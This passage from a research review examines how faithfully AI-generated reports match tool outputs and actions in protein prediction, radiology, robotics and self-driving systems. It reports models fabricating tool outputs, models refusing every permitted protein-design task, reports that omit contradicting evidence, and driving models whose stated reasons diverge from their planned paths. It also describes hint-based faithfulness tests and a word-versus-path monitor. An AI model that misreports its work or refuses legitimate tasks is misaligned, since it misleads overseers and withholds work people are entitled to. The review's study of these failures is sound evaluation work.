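A list of alternatives preserved more of the uncertainty. The correct pose was GPT-5's first choice in five of the ten cases and among its first three in seven. A chemist would therefore have found the correct pose more often by testing three in the laboratory than by trusting a single recommendation. In the other three cases, the list did not help because it did not include the correct pose.

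### Reading AlphaFold's scores well

Some language models can use a protein predictor's confidence data better than people do. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which language models examine AlphaFold 3's output for eight protein designs and select the best three. Eleven specialists also did this task, with a two-hour limit and no AI.

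| Who selected the designs | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 |
| Seven specialists, most with experience of such tools | 0.74 |
| Four specialists with the minimum qualifications | 0.62 |

Each model attempted the task ten times. The groups of people were small, and the margins of error for Claude Sonnet 4 and the more experienced group overlap. Scores also varied greatly between models, with three others scoring 0.05 or less. Many models sometimes invented tool outputs instead of calling the tool, and only the two leading models never did. Seven of the 15 models refused every task because of its possible misuse.

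The score measures only which designs the model selects. A model that picks the best three may still write a report that presents them as equally certain or omits how close the fourth came. Cai and colleagues did not test whether a reader could tell from the model's words how much to rely on each design.

### When the predictor is confidently wrong

A summary of AlphaFold's confidence can mislead even if every score is right. For example, a protein might have two rigid parts of 100 residues each, joined by a flexible link of 20. If the confidence score (pLDDT) is 94 in the rigid parts and 40 in the link, the average is 89. The summary "AlphaFold predicts this structure with an average confidence of 89" would be accurate and sound reassuring, but it would omit the low confidence in the link.

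But pLDDT is a local score, so it does not show whether the two parts are in the right position relative to each other. A chemist who wants to place a drug in the gap between them needs the predicted aligned error for that. A complete report would state that AlphaFold's confidence is high for both parts but not for how they fit together. The local scores would matter more to a chemist interested only in a site inside one of the parts.

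The report can also convey too much confidence when the scores it relies on are wrong. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction a "structural hallucination" if its pLDDT is high but the structure is far from the experimental one. It finds little of this problem in single protein chains, but more in flexible proteins and in complexes of several molecules. One likely reason is that predictors were trained on few such complexes.

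The difference is large for molecular glues, small molecules that hold two proteins together. Gao and colleagues measured how well different scores rank predicted structures by their actual error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. pLDDT reached 0.42, while their own score, which combines pLDDT with data from inside the predictor, reached 0.73.

The extra data show how the predictor's internal representation changes as it builds the structure step by step. Ordinary output omits these data, so a reporting model never receives them and cannot report them, even if it is told to be more careful.

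The wording of the report can at least avoid adding to the error. "AlphaFold gives this region a pLDDT of 92" remains true even if the predicted structure is wrong. Rewording that as "this region is 92% certain to be correct" introduces a new error, because pLDDT is not a probability.

Some wrong structures also contain visible errors. In complexes predicted by Boltz-1, a system similar to AlphaFold 3, Gao and colleagues found atoms less than 1.5 ångströms apart, which is too close to be physically possible. Ordinary software can search the predicted coordinates for such collisions and add them to the report, whatever the confidence score. A structure without collisions can still be wrong, so a report on a molecular glue should also mention that pLDDT is a weaker guide for molecular glue complexes than for a single protein.

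## How closely do written reports follow what an image model found?

Readers expect a radiology report to describe normal findings as well as abnormal ones, but an object detector lists only what it found. A language model that writes the report from that list must therefore either add material of its own or leave out the normal findings.

### A chest X-ray report from a few boxes

Niraula and Stubblefield (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Translate Machine Results to Human Results*, built two versions of a system that turns an image model's findings into a written report. In both, the object detector YOLO searched chest X-rays for 14 kinds of abnormality. One version gave GPT-3.5 only the label, confidence score and position of each detection, as text. The other gave GPT-4 Vision the X-ray with boxes drawn around the detections, so the language model could also describe things the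 detector had not marked.

In the paper's example from the text-only version, a radiologist had found a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the patient's left side and signs of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) at the base of the right lung. The detector marked the effusion, and GPT-3.5 wrote a full report.

| GPT-3.5's report | Basis in the detector's output |
|---|---|
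| Pleural effusion | The label |
| On the right | The position of the box, with the sides apparently reversed |
| In the middle lung field | The height of the box in the image |
| Clear edges in the front and side views | None |
| No lung collapse | At most, the lack of an atelectasis box |
| No significant displacement of the mediastinum, the area between the lungs | None, because the 14 categories do not include it |

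The last statement fits the radiologist's report, which describes the outline of the mediastinum as normal. But the detector had not checked the outline, so GPT-3.5 was right by luck.

The report probably gave the wrong side because hospitals display X-rays as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the left lung appears on the right of the image. The word "middle" came from ordinary software, which converted the height of each box into "upper", "middle" or "lower" before GPT-3.5 received it. Effusions collect at the base of the lung because of gravity, but the software had no rule for that. GPT-3.5 may have just copied the word, and a checker who compared the report only with GPT-3.5's input would miss the error.

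### Why similarity to a radiologist's report is a different test

Niraula and Stubblefield compared the text-only version's reports with those of radiologists. Software turned each report into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Scores ranged from 0.804 to 0.934 and averaged 0.88. The researchers conclude that a language model can accurately describe what the detector found.

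If the example above was among the test cases, a report that put the effusion on the wrong side scored at least 0.804. The paper gives no score for reports paired with the wrong patient, so it is unclear how much of the 0.88 comes from vocabulary that all chest X-ray reports share.

As with the weather reports scored against an expert's text, even a perfect similarity score would not show that the report matches the detector's output. Suppose the detector marks an effusion and an enlarged heart, while the radiologist reports an effusion and atelectasis. A report that lists the detector's two findings is faithful to the detector but shares only one finding with the radiologist's report. A report that lists the radiologist's two findings would score higher, even though it omits the enlarged heart and adds atelectasis, which the detector did not mark.

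For the GPT-4 version, 47 people, most with technical rather than clinical backgrounds, rated a mixture of AI and human reports. They found 87.9% of GPT-4's reports clear, compared with 97.2% of radiologists' reports, and trusted the accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 88.9% for radiologists. (The paper gives GPT-4's average clarity as 4.88 out of 5, but the published answers average 3.88.) These ratings are opinions, and Niraula and Stubblefield acknowledge that they did not systematically test factual accuracy.

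Several participants objected that GPT-4 described normal anatomy at length. Those descriptions cannot have come from the detector, because all its categories are abnormalities. GPT-4 must have based them on its own reading of the image or on what such reports usually contain, and the text does not show which.

### What "no other abnormality" rests on

The sentence "There is no pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) could follow from any of these situations:

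- The detector looked for a pneumothorax and gave it a very low score.
- The detector gave it a score just below the cut-off.
- The detector has no category for pneumothorax.
- The detector did not run, or its output never arrived.

The sentence reads the same in all four cases, although only a low score gives it any support. Leaving it out does not solve the problem. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a radiology report doesn't mention a disease, readers generally assume the radiologist did not see it.

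Some evaluation methods reward unsupported claims that a finding is absent. Roschewitz and colleagues give an example using GREEN, a score based on a language model's count of the findings that two reports share. The patient had fluid around both lungs (pleural effusion) and small kidney stones. A report that copied the radiologist's long list of normal findings but wrongly stated that there was no pleural effusion scored 0.88. A two-sentence report that correctly identified the effusion scored 0.22.

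The researchers therefore trained their own system with a measure that counts only abnormal findings. This removes the reward for padding, but it scores a report that says "no nodules" the same as one that doesn't mention nodules, whether or not a tool looked for them. A separate part of the training reward scores how well the system works through its checklist.

A report could avoid the ambiguity by stating what the detector checked for: "The detector checked for 14 conditions and marked one, a pleural effusion. It did not assess anything else." Ordinary software can write this from the detector's list of categories.

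### Systems that keep a trace

RadAgent, built by Roschewitz and colleagues, writes reports on chest CT scans and saves the steps that led to each one. An existing model, CT-Chat, produces a draft. A language model then works through a nine-point checklist, choosing from ten tools to check the draft and updating a list of findings as it goes. The final report summarises the last version of that list, and a clinician can read every tool call behind it.

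To test the system's "faithfulness", the researchers added hints, such as a suggestion that the scan showed calcified arteries, to requests about 1,000 scans. Each scan had one correct and one false hint. When a hint changed a finding, they checked whether the report or the trace acknowledged its influence. RadAgent acknowledged it in 37.0% of these cases and CT-Chat in none.

Even with a full trace, most of the changes that hints caused went unacknowledged. But this figure doesn't measure whether a system's report agrees with the record, since a system could acknowledge every hint and still misstate what its tools returned.

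One of the printed traces shows such a disagreement. The draft listed tiny lung nodules and mild emphysema, a form of lung damage. A separate classifier put the probability of nodules at 43%, which it labelled negative, and gave low probabilities for the other conditions it covers, including emphysema. The final report kept both findings and did not mention the classifier.

RadAgent's instructions encourage this. Under them, the language model must find a consensus based on what most tools found and leave contradictions out of the report, and it need not name its tools. The findings behind that consensus are also not all independent, because CT-Chat writes the draft and answers most of the later questions about the scan. It can outnumber the classifier by giving the same answer several times.

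In another trace, RadAgent based a claim of absence on only five slices of a scan. After a tool that examines whole scans had failed, RadAgent extracted the slices, each about 50 slices from the next, and used another model to look for medical devices in them. That model's output listed several devices and included a statement that no others were "readily apparent". The final report repeated this without mentioning that it was based on five slices.

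*EviAgent* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system with a similar aim. Its tools classify diseases, locate them in the image and retrieve four reports on similar cases. A language model condenses the results into a list of evidence and writes the report from that list.

| System | What the researchers measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadAgent | Acknowledged hints, among those that changed a finding | 37.0% | CT-Chat: 0% |
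| RadAgent | Correct findings that survived a false hint | 83.7% | CT-Chat: 58.9% |
| EviAgent | Similarity to radiologists' reports on 14 conditions, out of 100 | 43.6 | Same language model without tools: 26.1 |
| EviAgent | Accuracy as rated by another language model, out of 10 | 6.04 | Same language model without tools: 3.94 |

None of these figures compares the report with the tool outputs. The closest evidence for EviAgent is that its similarity score fell from 43.6 to 23.1 when Qi and colleagues removed the disease classifier. This drop shows that the reports depend on the classifier, but not how often they misstate its results.

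Qi and colleagues also trace the errors in one report to their source. EviAgent reported an opacity in the left lung and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), but the radiologist had described opacities at the base of both lungs and mild congestion. The evidence list contained the same two errors, so the researchers conclude that the language model faithfully passed on what the tools found.

That holds for these two findings but not for the whole report. The evidence list includes only "support devices", while the report specifies a central line and a breathing tube through the mouth or nose. The radiologist had described a tube through the neck. The language model may have guessed these details from the image or taken them from the retrieved reports, which describe other patients.

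The side of the opacity may be wrong too. The printed coordinates place it on the left of the image, which on a normally displayed X-ray is the patient's right lung. The box around the heart extends further towards the right of the image, which suggests that the X-ray is displayed normally. If so, EviAgent made the same mistake as the YOLO system, and readers can notice it by checking the trace.

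Agreement with tools can be measured directly. In *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), several models answer a question about an image, and another language model decides whether each answer agrees with each tool's output. An answer that agrees with three of four tools scores 0.75. *DART* uses these scores to choose between answers, not to evaluate reports, and a single yes or no per tool would be too coarse for a report with 20 statements. The same method could have caught the central line if it had been applied to each statement separately.

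### Two translations in a row

In some systems, the model that writes the report receives only another model's words. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots*, sent a four-legged robot through a laboratory set up as a construction site. Software took one frame per second from its camera, and three models processed the frames in four steps:

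1. Gemma-3, a language model that can also process images, describes the frame.
2. Llama-3.3 uses the description and the relevant safety regulations to write two rules for a safe scene and two for an unsafe one.
3. Gemma-3 receives the frame again and judges it by these rules.
4. DeepSeek-R1 combines the judgements and their timestamps into a safety report.

The system labelled 92.2% of unsafe frames as unsafe in the easiest of three scenarios, 85.9% in the next and 78.6% in the hardest. These figures come from the third step. The final report, which the safety manager reads, is the only text Naderi and colleagues did not score. They left it unscored because it compresses and reorganises the evidence, but that compression could also remove a hazard.

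Information disappears before the final step too. Gemma-3 rates each hazard from 1 to 5 but passes on only "safe" or "unsafe" and a one-sentence reason. A moderate hazard, rated 3, reaches DeepSeek-R1 as "safe", so the report can include it only if the reason mentions it.

In one false alarm, an error in the first description carried through every later step. Gemma-3 described a blue water container as a paint can on a rolling stand, but the stand was behind the container. Llama-3.3 then wrote a rule about storing liquids on rolling stands, Gemma-3 found that the scene broke the rule, and DeepSeek-R1 added an entry about hazardous materials. Each later step followed from its input, so comparing the report with the judgements would not have revealed the error.

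Gemma-3 received the original frame a second time, but with a rule based on its own mistake. A different model with no access to the first description would have been a more independent check. The saved descriptions and timestamps at least let the researchers find the frame and see what had gone wrong.

### Naming what a network responded to

An image classifier returns a label, such as "American chameleon", but not the reason for it. Researchers can learn more by examining its channels, internal units that each respond to some visual pattern. A method called concept relevance propagation identifies the channels that contributed most to a prediction. For each one, it returns a heatmap of where the channel responded and example images that activate it strongly, but no description in words.

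*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate an image model's findings in separate steps. To name a channel in the image model, GPT-4o receives only example images and their heatmaps and describes what they have in common. It then receives the name, the original image, the heatmap and the prediction, and explains how they are connected. Finally, it summarises these explanations without seeing any images. GPT-4o can't choose a name to suit the prediction because it hasn't seen the prediction when it names the channel. Readers can also examine each name before they read the explanation that uses it.

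The name given to a channel in an image classifier is itself a translation that nobody has verified. The classifier contains no correct name to check it against, whereas a checker can compare a loan letter with its SHAP table.

GPT-4o named one channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". In a photo of a cheeseburger, the channel responded to the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. The channel may respond to parallel edges of any material, in which case "wooden" is wrong, even though the explanation sounds reasonable. Researchers could test the name by showing the classifier metal pipes, plastic straws and a wooden board and measuring the channel's response, but Kůr and colleagues did not do this.

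The prompt also makes wrong names harder to notice. If the named object is missing from the image, the prompt requires GPT-4o to check whether that object often appears with the things shown. GPT-4o can report a misidentification, but it can also use a loose association to explain a mismatch that might otherwise reveal the wrong name.

Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations for eight images. The volunteers agreed in 78% of answers that a channel's name described a pattern in the example images, but in only 61% that its description identified the highlighted part of the original image. Agreement about the highlighted part was 85% for the most important channel and between 52% and 58% for the other four. Because the ratings measure whether the words fit the pictures, they don't establish whether the words describe what the channel responds to.

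The numbers in a summary can also mislead. For a photo of a lizard, GPT-4o attributed 40.62% of the relevance to the pattern "lizards" and smaller shares to four others. The five shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out every other channel. A reader could easily mistake 40.62% for the pattern's share of the whole decision.

### Can a model tell what a missing input would change?

Many of these problems would matter less if reports included a warning whenever the reporting model lacked an image, a view or a tool result. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether models that process both text and images can detect when an input they need is missing. They gave ten models one of two inputs and asked for an answer, a prediction of the answer with both inputs, and a statement of whether the available input was sufficient. They then supplied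 both inputs and compared the answers.

| Task | The two inputs | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres of a film | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | Text and picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Questions about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | Text and picture | 0% | 7.4% |

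The figures are medians across models and conditions. Actual changes exceeded predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed. In the network and function tasks, both inputs contained the same information, so predicting no change was reasonable. The models' answers changed anyway, which suggests they read one form better than the other.

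When a model said its input was insufficient on the film and driving tasks, it was usually right. But models often gave no warning when they needed more input. Among answers that changed with the second input, the typical model had given a warning for 13.9% on the film task and 58.6% on the driving task.

Part of the gap comes from a sentence in the prompt that described repeating an answer as normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this sentence for two models, the median share of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The film figures also depend on counting any difference between two lists of genres as a change, but a looser rule still gave 62.9%.

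The models were better at identifying useful evidence they had received. When they saw all six camera views and pointed to one set of three in their account, that set contained the evidence in 97.3% of cases, though this test had only 55 questions.

These models were describing their own answers, not a separate detector's output. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a reporting model's statement that it had enough information. Ordinary software can instead record which views and tools were available and list the missing ones at the top of the report.

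## Does a robot's or vehicle's account match what it did?

A household robot can record video, sound and joint positions for months. Nobody can review all of that, so an account of what the robot did depends on what software has kept and selected. In some newer robots and cars, the model that plans the movement also writes the explanation, without drawing on a log.

### From sentence templates to language models

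Early systems filled in fixed sentence templates. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) describes one built for a service robot that escorts visitors and carries objects at Carnegie Mellon University. The software divides a route into segments and produces sentences such as "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". Users can choose the wording (from map coordinates to corridor names), the level of detail, and which part of the route to cover.

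Every number and place name comes from the map or the route, so the text is faithful if it uses the route the robot actually took. But templates cover only what their writers foresaw. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. Their narratives contain places, turns, distances and times, so they could show that a trip took too long but not explain why.

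Language models made it possible to ask about causes. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, used GPT-4 to explain why a robot had failed at kitchen tasks:

1. Software lists the objects in each video frame with their states and positions, and labels any sounds.
2. It keeps the frames in which this list changes, a sound starts or stops, or a step of the plan ends.
3. GPT-4 looks at the description of the last frame of each step and decides whether the step succeeded.
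4. If a step failed, GPT-4 receives the earlier key frames and explains the cause. If every step succeeded, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one case, the robot tried to put a pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. GPT-4 traced the failure to eight seconds earlier, when the robot had dropped the pot.

| What GPT-4 used | Correct explanations, failed actions | Correct explanations, faulty plans |
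|---|---|---|
| The full method | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Only the last frame of each step | 76.7% | 71.9% |
| Its own free summary of all the sensor data | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The last frame of a step can show that the gripper is empty, but not when the pot fell. GPT-4's free-form summary did even worse, although the model had received all the sensor data as text, apparently because the summary left out details that the model later needed.

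These figures come from a simulation with perfect object detection, and accuracy was slightly lower with a real robot arm. The robot failed its task in every test case, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 would wrongly report a problem in a successful run.

Some information never reached GPT-4. The software kept only objects involved in the task and those near them, so a vase the robot knocked over elsewhere might not appear. It also gave each sound the closest label from a fixed list, so an unlisted sound would get a wrong label. In the tests with real recordings, accuracy on failed actions fell by around 20% without sound. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which describes a later narration system, left sound out of its comparison with REFLECT because its robot had no microphone.

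A more recent approach gives the language model a smaller role. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use logical rules to compare runs of a factory inspection task by duration, number of steps and amount of human help, and to classify each run as typical or atypical. The language model only shortens the resulting text.

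A run is typical if its values fall within the narrowest ranges that cover a set share of past runs. If that share is 80%, and eight of ten past runs took 60–67 seconds while the others took 80 and 95, a run of 80 seconds is atypical. "Typical" only means common, though. If the robot needed a lot of help in most past runs, needing a lot of help is typical, and a reader could mistake the word for reassurance.

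Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found that the shortened texts were clearer and close in meaning to the originals. As with the radiology reports, similarity is a weak test of faithfulness, because changing "more expensive" to "less expensive" reverses the comparison but leaves nearly all the words the same.

### What a robot's memory loses

For longer periods, *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) arranges the record as a tree. Sensor data are at the bottom, and the higher levels summarise events in words. To answer a question, a language model starts with the summaries and opens only the branches that seem relevant.

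This saves computing time, but the model can miss a branch whose summary omits the relevant detail. In tests of a newer version, most failures occurred because the model didn't correctly retrieve information that was still in the tree.

The newer version also deletes memories. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) give each memory a lifetime. When it expires, a language model decides whether to keep the memory, using rules learned from users' feedback. For example, if a user asks about lost keys and the robot has deleted the relevant memory, the user can tell it that such things matter, and it will keep similar memories in future.

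Forgetting made the memory 45% smaller and reduced the computation needed per question by 35%. But in simulated household tasks, systems that forgot answered only about half as many first-round questions correctly as the same kind of system without it. In the second round, after feedback, the full system did about as well on short histories as the one without forgetting.

Learning from feedback suits everyday questions about keys, which people ask repeatedly. It suits accidents less well, because the robot may have deleted the evidence before anyone asks about it. Feedback can then only protect future recordings, though the system can at least tell the user that details are missing.

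The newest events may be missing too. On the humanoid robot ARMAR-7, the memory was on average 47 seconds behind events while the robot was active, and up to 7.2 minutes behind when a lot happened at once. The robot answers from the last finished version of its memory tree, so someone who asks "What just happened?" right after a collision could get an account that ends before the collision. Each answer should give the time of the last event in the tree, and a separate log could keep records of collisions and emergency stops from being deleted.

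### Summaries of how an agent usually behaves

Before people put a robot to work, they need to know how it generally behaves, not just what it did on one occasion. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo summarize the general behavior of seven software agents in small grid worlds with doors, keys, lava and moving obstacles. Six of the agents had learned by trial and error, and one acted at random.

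The researchers recorded 50 episodes (complete attempts at the task) per agent. Simple rules turned each observation and action into words, such as "turn left". GPT-4 Turbo then read all 50 episodes and wrote ten summaries of the agent's behaviour. Software measured how close each summary was in meaning to the average of all ten. The researchers used the fifth closest, because those nearest the average were too general and those furthest away too specific.

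Rare behaviour can disappear at several points in this process. If a robot does something dangerous in 1% of episodes, there is a 60% chance that a sample of 50 contains no example. A sample would need 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Even if the behaviour occurs in the sample, the language model may leave it out, because its task is to describe general patterns. And if only one of the ten summaries mentions it, the researchers will probably choose another.

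The agents' ordinary failures suggest that sampling is not the only problem. One agent, which could see only nearby squares, failed to unlock a door in 23% of 500 test episodes, so a sample of 50 should contain about 11 failures. Yet the main points the paper lists from the agent's summary include that it finds keys and doors efficiently and uses them correctly, but not that it often fails.

Six graduate students who work with such agents watched videos of about two minutes and summarised them. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with half credit for partial matches. By the same scoring, 82% of the language model's points were correct. The 81% is weak evidence of how well the summaries cover rare behaviour, since the students would seldom see it in two minutes of video either.

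One summary claimed that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which none of the experts accepted. They had watched the agent, but a reader who has only the summary can't check the claim against its behaviour. In a separate study with 192 participants, 75.5% found the text more helpful than a video summary for understanding the agent. But participants were not significantly better at picking out the right agent with the text than with the video, so their preference is weak evidence that they understood its behaviour better.

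### When the same model writes and drives

A vision-language-action model takes in images and instructions and produces both text and movements. In a car, it might write "Stop for the red light" and plan a path as a list of positions for the next few seconds.

This is self-description, because no separate model reports on the driving. The text may be part of the process that produces the path, or it may only accompany it. As with a separate reporting model, the overseer still has to judge whether the words are a reliable guide to what the machine is doing. The planned path can help with this but, like a log of a robot's position, it doesn't show why the machine acts as it does.

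In ordinary driving, the sentences written by Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, carry some information about the path it plans. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, gave a language model only the sentences Alpamayo had written for 1,181 short recordings. In 84.3% of cases, the language model correctly predicted whether the planned path would end in a stop, a moderate improvement over the 75.5% it would have achieved by always guessing "no stop".

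One reason is that many of the sentences are vague. In 36.9% of the recordings, Alpamayo wrote a sentence that it also used for a path with the opposite outcome. The most common one, which begins "Keep distance to the lead vehicle", accompanied 245 paths between 10 and 208 metres long. Each path covers 6.4 seconds, so the average speeds range from 6 to 117 km/h. The sentence may be faithful in every case, but a reader can't tell from it whether the car will stop. Feng and colleagues also show that manipulated images can make the planned path dangerous without changing the sentence.

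### Does changing the words change the path?

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the words influence the movement. They took the text that four driving models had written, changed it, and had each model plan a new path from the same images. They made five kinds of change:

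- delete the text
- replace it with meaningless dots
- insert a decision from another scene
- rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left"
- negate the decision, for example by replacing a stop with a statement that the way is clear

A model might react to any new wording, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase. They subtracted the shift from the paraphrase from the shift from each change. If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 m and a reversed decision moves it by 0.8 m, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 m. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when the model received no camera images.

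| Model | Deleted | Dots | Other scene | Rewritten | Negated | No camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.11 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | 0.02 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

The figures are averages over the whole path, and ORION's come from a different set of scenes. Removing the text shifted AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than most changes to its meaning did. Changing the meaning clearly shifted Alpamayo-1.5's path, but at most 19% as much as removing the camera images did.

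Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between words and movement is weak, but this may be too harsh for Alpamayo-1.5. Removing all the images is an extreme change, while moving left instead of right within a lane may take only a metre or two. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 m on average, which could matter a lot in traffic.

The researchers also compared the unedited text with the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 66 of 74 cases. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. This test may exaggerate the mismatch because it relies on where the path ends. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of its original heading.

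Even so, the comparison shows that a model's words can match its direction without having much effect on its path. AutoVLA's words usually matched its direction, but negating them moved its path by only 4 cm. Alpamayo-1.5's words matched its direction much less often, yet changing them had a larger effect. AutoVLA's words and path probably agree because the images shape both. A picture of a red light can lead a model to write "stop" and to brake, even if the word has no effect on the braking.

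A passenger who wants to know where the car is about to go only needs the car's text to match what it does. An investigator who wants to know why it crashed, or an engineer who hopes to correct its driving by correcting its text, also needs to know whether the text affected what the car did.

In a final test, the researchers digitally removed the object that a model had given as its reason. The models then stopped mentioning the object, so their text responded to the scene, but their planned paths did not always change to match. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path as before. The paper does not report how often such mismatches occurred.

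### Training the words and the path to agree

Training can improve a model's driving without improving its explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its movement. They compared the driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after training that rewards good results. After the training, it often planned better paths even when its text had not improved or had become worse.

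They therefore trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check the text. It divides each explanation into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then makes five comparisons:

1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification fit the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

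The fifth check is useful because a decision can be too general. If the justification is that a cyclist is close ahead and the decision is to slow down, a path that slows the vehicle only slightly might pass the fourth check but fail the fifth.

Pinocchio learned from examples that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a driving model, rewarding it for planning an accurate path and for passing Pinocchio's checks. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, and none of its training scenes were from there.

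| Reward during training | Average distance from a human driver's path | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding accurate paths alone, rewarding consistency raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points and the path error by only about 4%. But nearly four in ten explanations still failed at least one check. Gemini also judged the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect how it judges.

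Foutter and colleagues suggest that faithful reasoning should help most in rare situations. To test this, they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both words and path in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes, and both models failed on nearly all the hazards.

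The researchers acknowledge that passing all five checks does not prove that the words caused the movement. A model could choose a path in some other way and then write an account that matches it.

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) trained for a causal link more directly. They first examined an existing model, MindDrive, whose stated speed decision contradicted its planned path in 83.5% of video frames. They used a simple rule to classify each path as a stop if the final speed was below 0.5 m/s, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changed by more than 1 m/s, and otherwise as keeping speed. The mismatch was 19.8% when they compared only whether the car would yield, by slowing or stopping.

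In one simulated drive, MindDrive repeatedly wrote that it was maintaining a slow or moderate speed while its planned speed increased, and it hit a pedestrian. These statements could have had little effect on the car, because the paths MindDrive chooses between when it makes a speed decision are nearly identical. In 86% of frames, the rule classified all seven options as the same decision.

Training data usually contain only one path per scene, so a model can learn to copy that path without using the decision. The researchers therefore added a different path for each safe and legal decision in a scene. The mismatch fell to 1.8% on ten test routes. When they forced the model to use another decision, its path matched the new decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27–30% for MindDrive, which is evidence that the decision affects the path as well as agreeing with it.

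But the car's actual movement differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The model keeps making new plans, so the car carries out only the beginning of each one. The model's statements are therefore a poor log of the journey, and an investigator would also need the recorded movement.

### Turning a sentence into a test

A monitor can compare words and path while the car is driving. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, built one for Alpamayo-1.5. Suppose the model writes "Slow for the cyclist". The monitor works as follows:

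1. It takes the planned path, which covers 6.4 seconds, and keeps one position (a waypoint) every 0.8 seconds.
2. For each waypoint, it calculates the speed, the acceleration and the sideways movement.
3. It finds the lane on a detailed map that best fits the path, and measures how far each waypoint lies to the left or right of the lane's centre.
4. Another AI model, the judge, receives the sentence and these numbers. It scores the match from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement).
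5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm.

The monitor should pass the path if the planned speed falls from 9 to 5 m/s and sound the alarm if it rises from 9 to 10 m/s. If the sentence were "Stop for the cyclist", slowing to 5 m/s would not be enough.

Map data is important on bends, where a car can move left within its lane while the road takes it right. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but its path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as described. A judge raised a false alarm without the map data but not with it.

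The researchers tested 100 pairs of sentences and paths. People had labeled the path as matching the sentence in 74 pairs, and as contradicting the sentence or failing to carry it out in the other 26. One simple version of the monitor used only a list of 200 phrases and fixed movement thresholds, with no judge.

| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
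|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without lane data | 19 | 16 | 2.9 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with lane data | 21 | 7 | 3.8 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with lane data | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Qwen3.5-4B with lane data | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 with lane data | 23 | 22 | 0.1 s |

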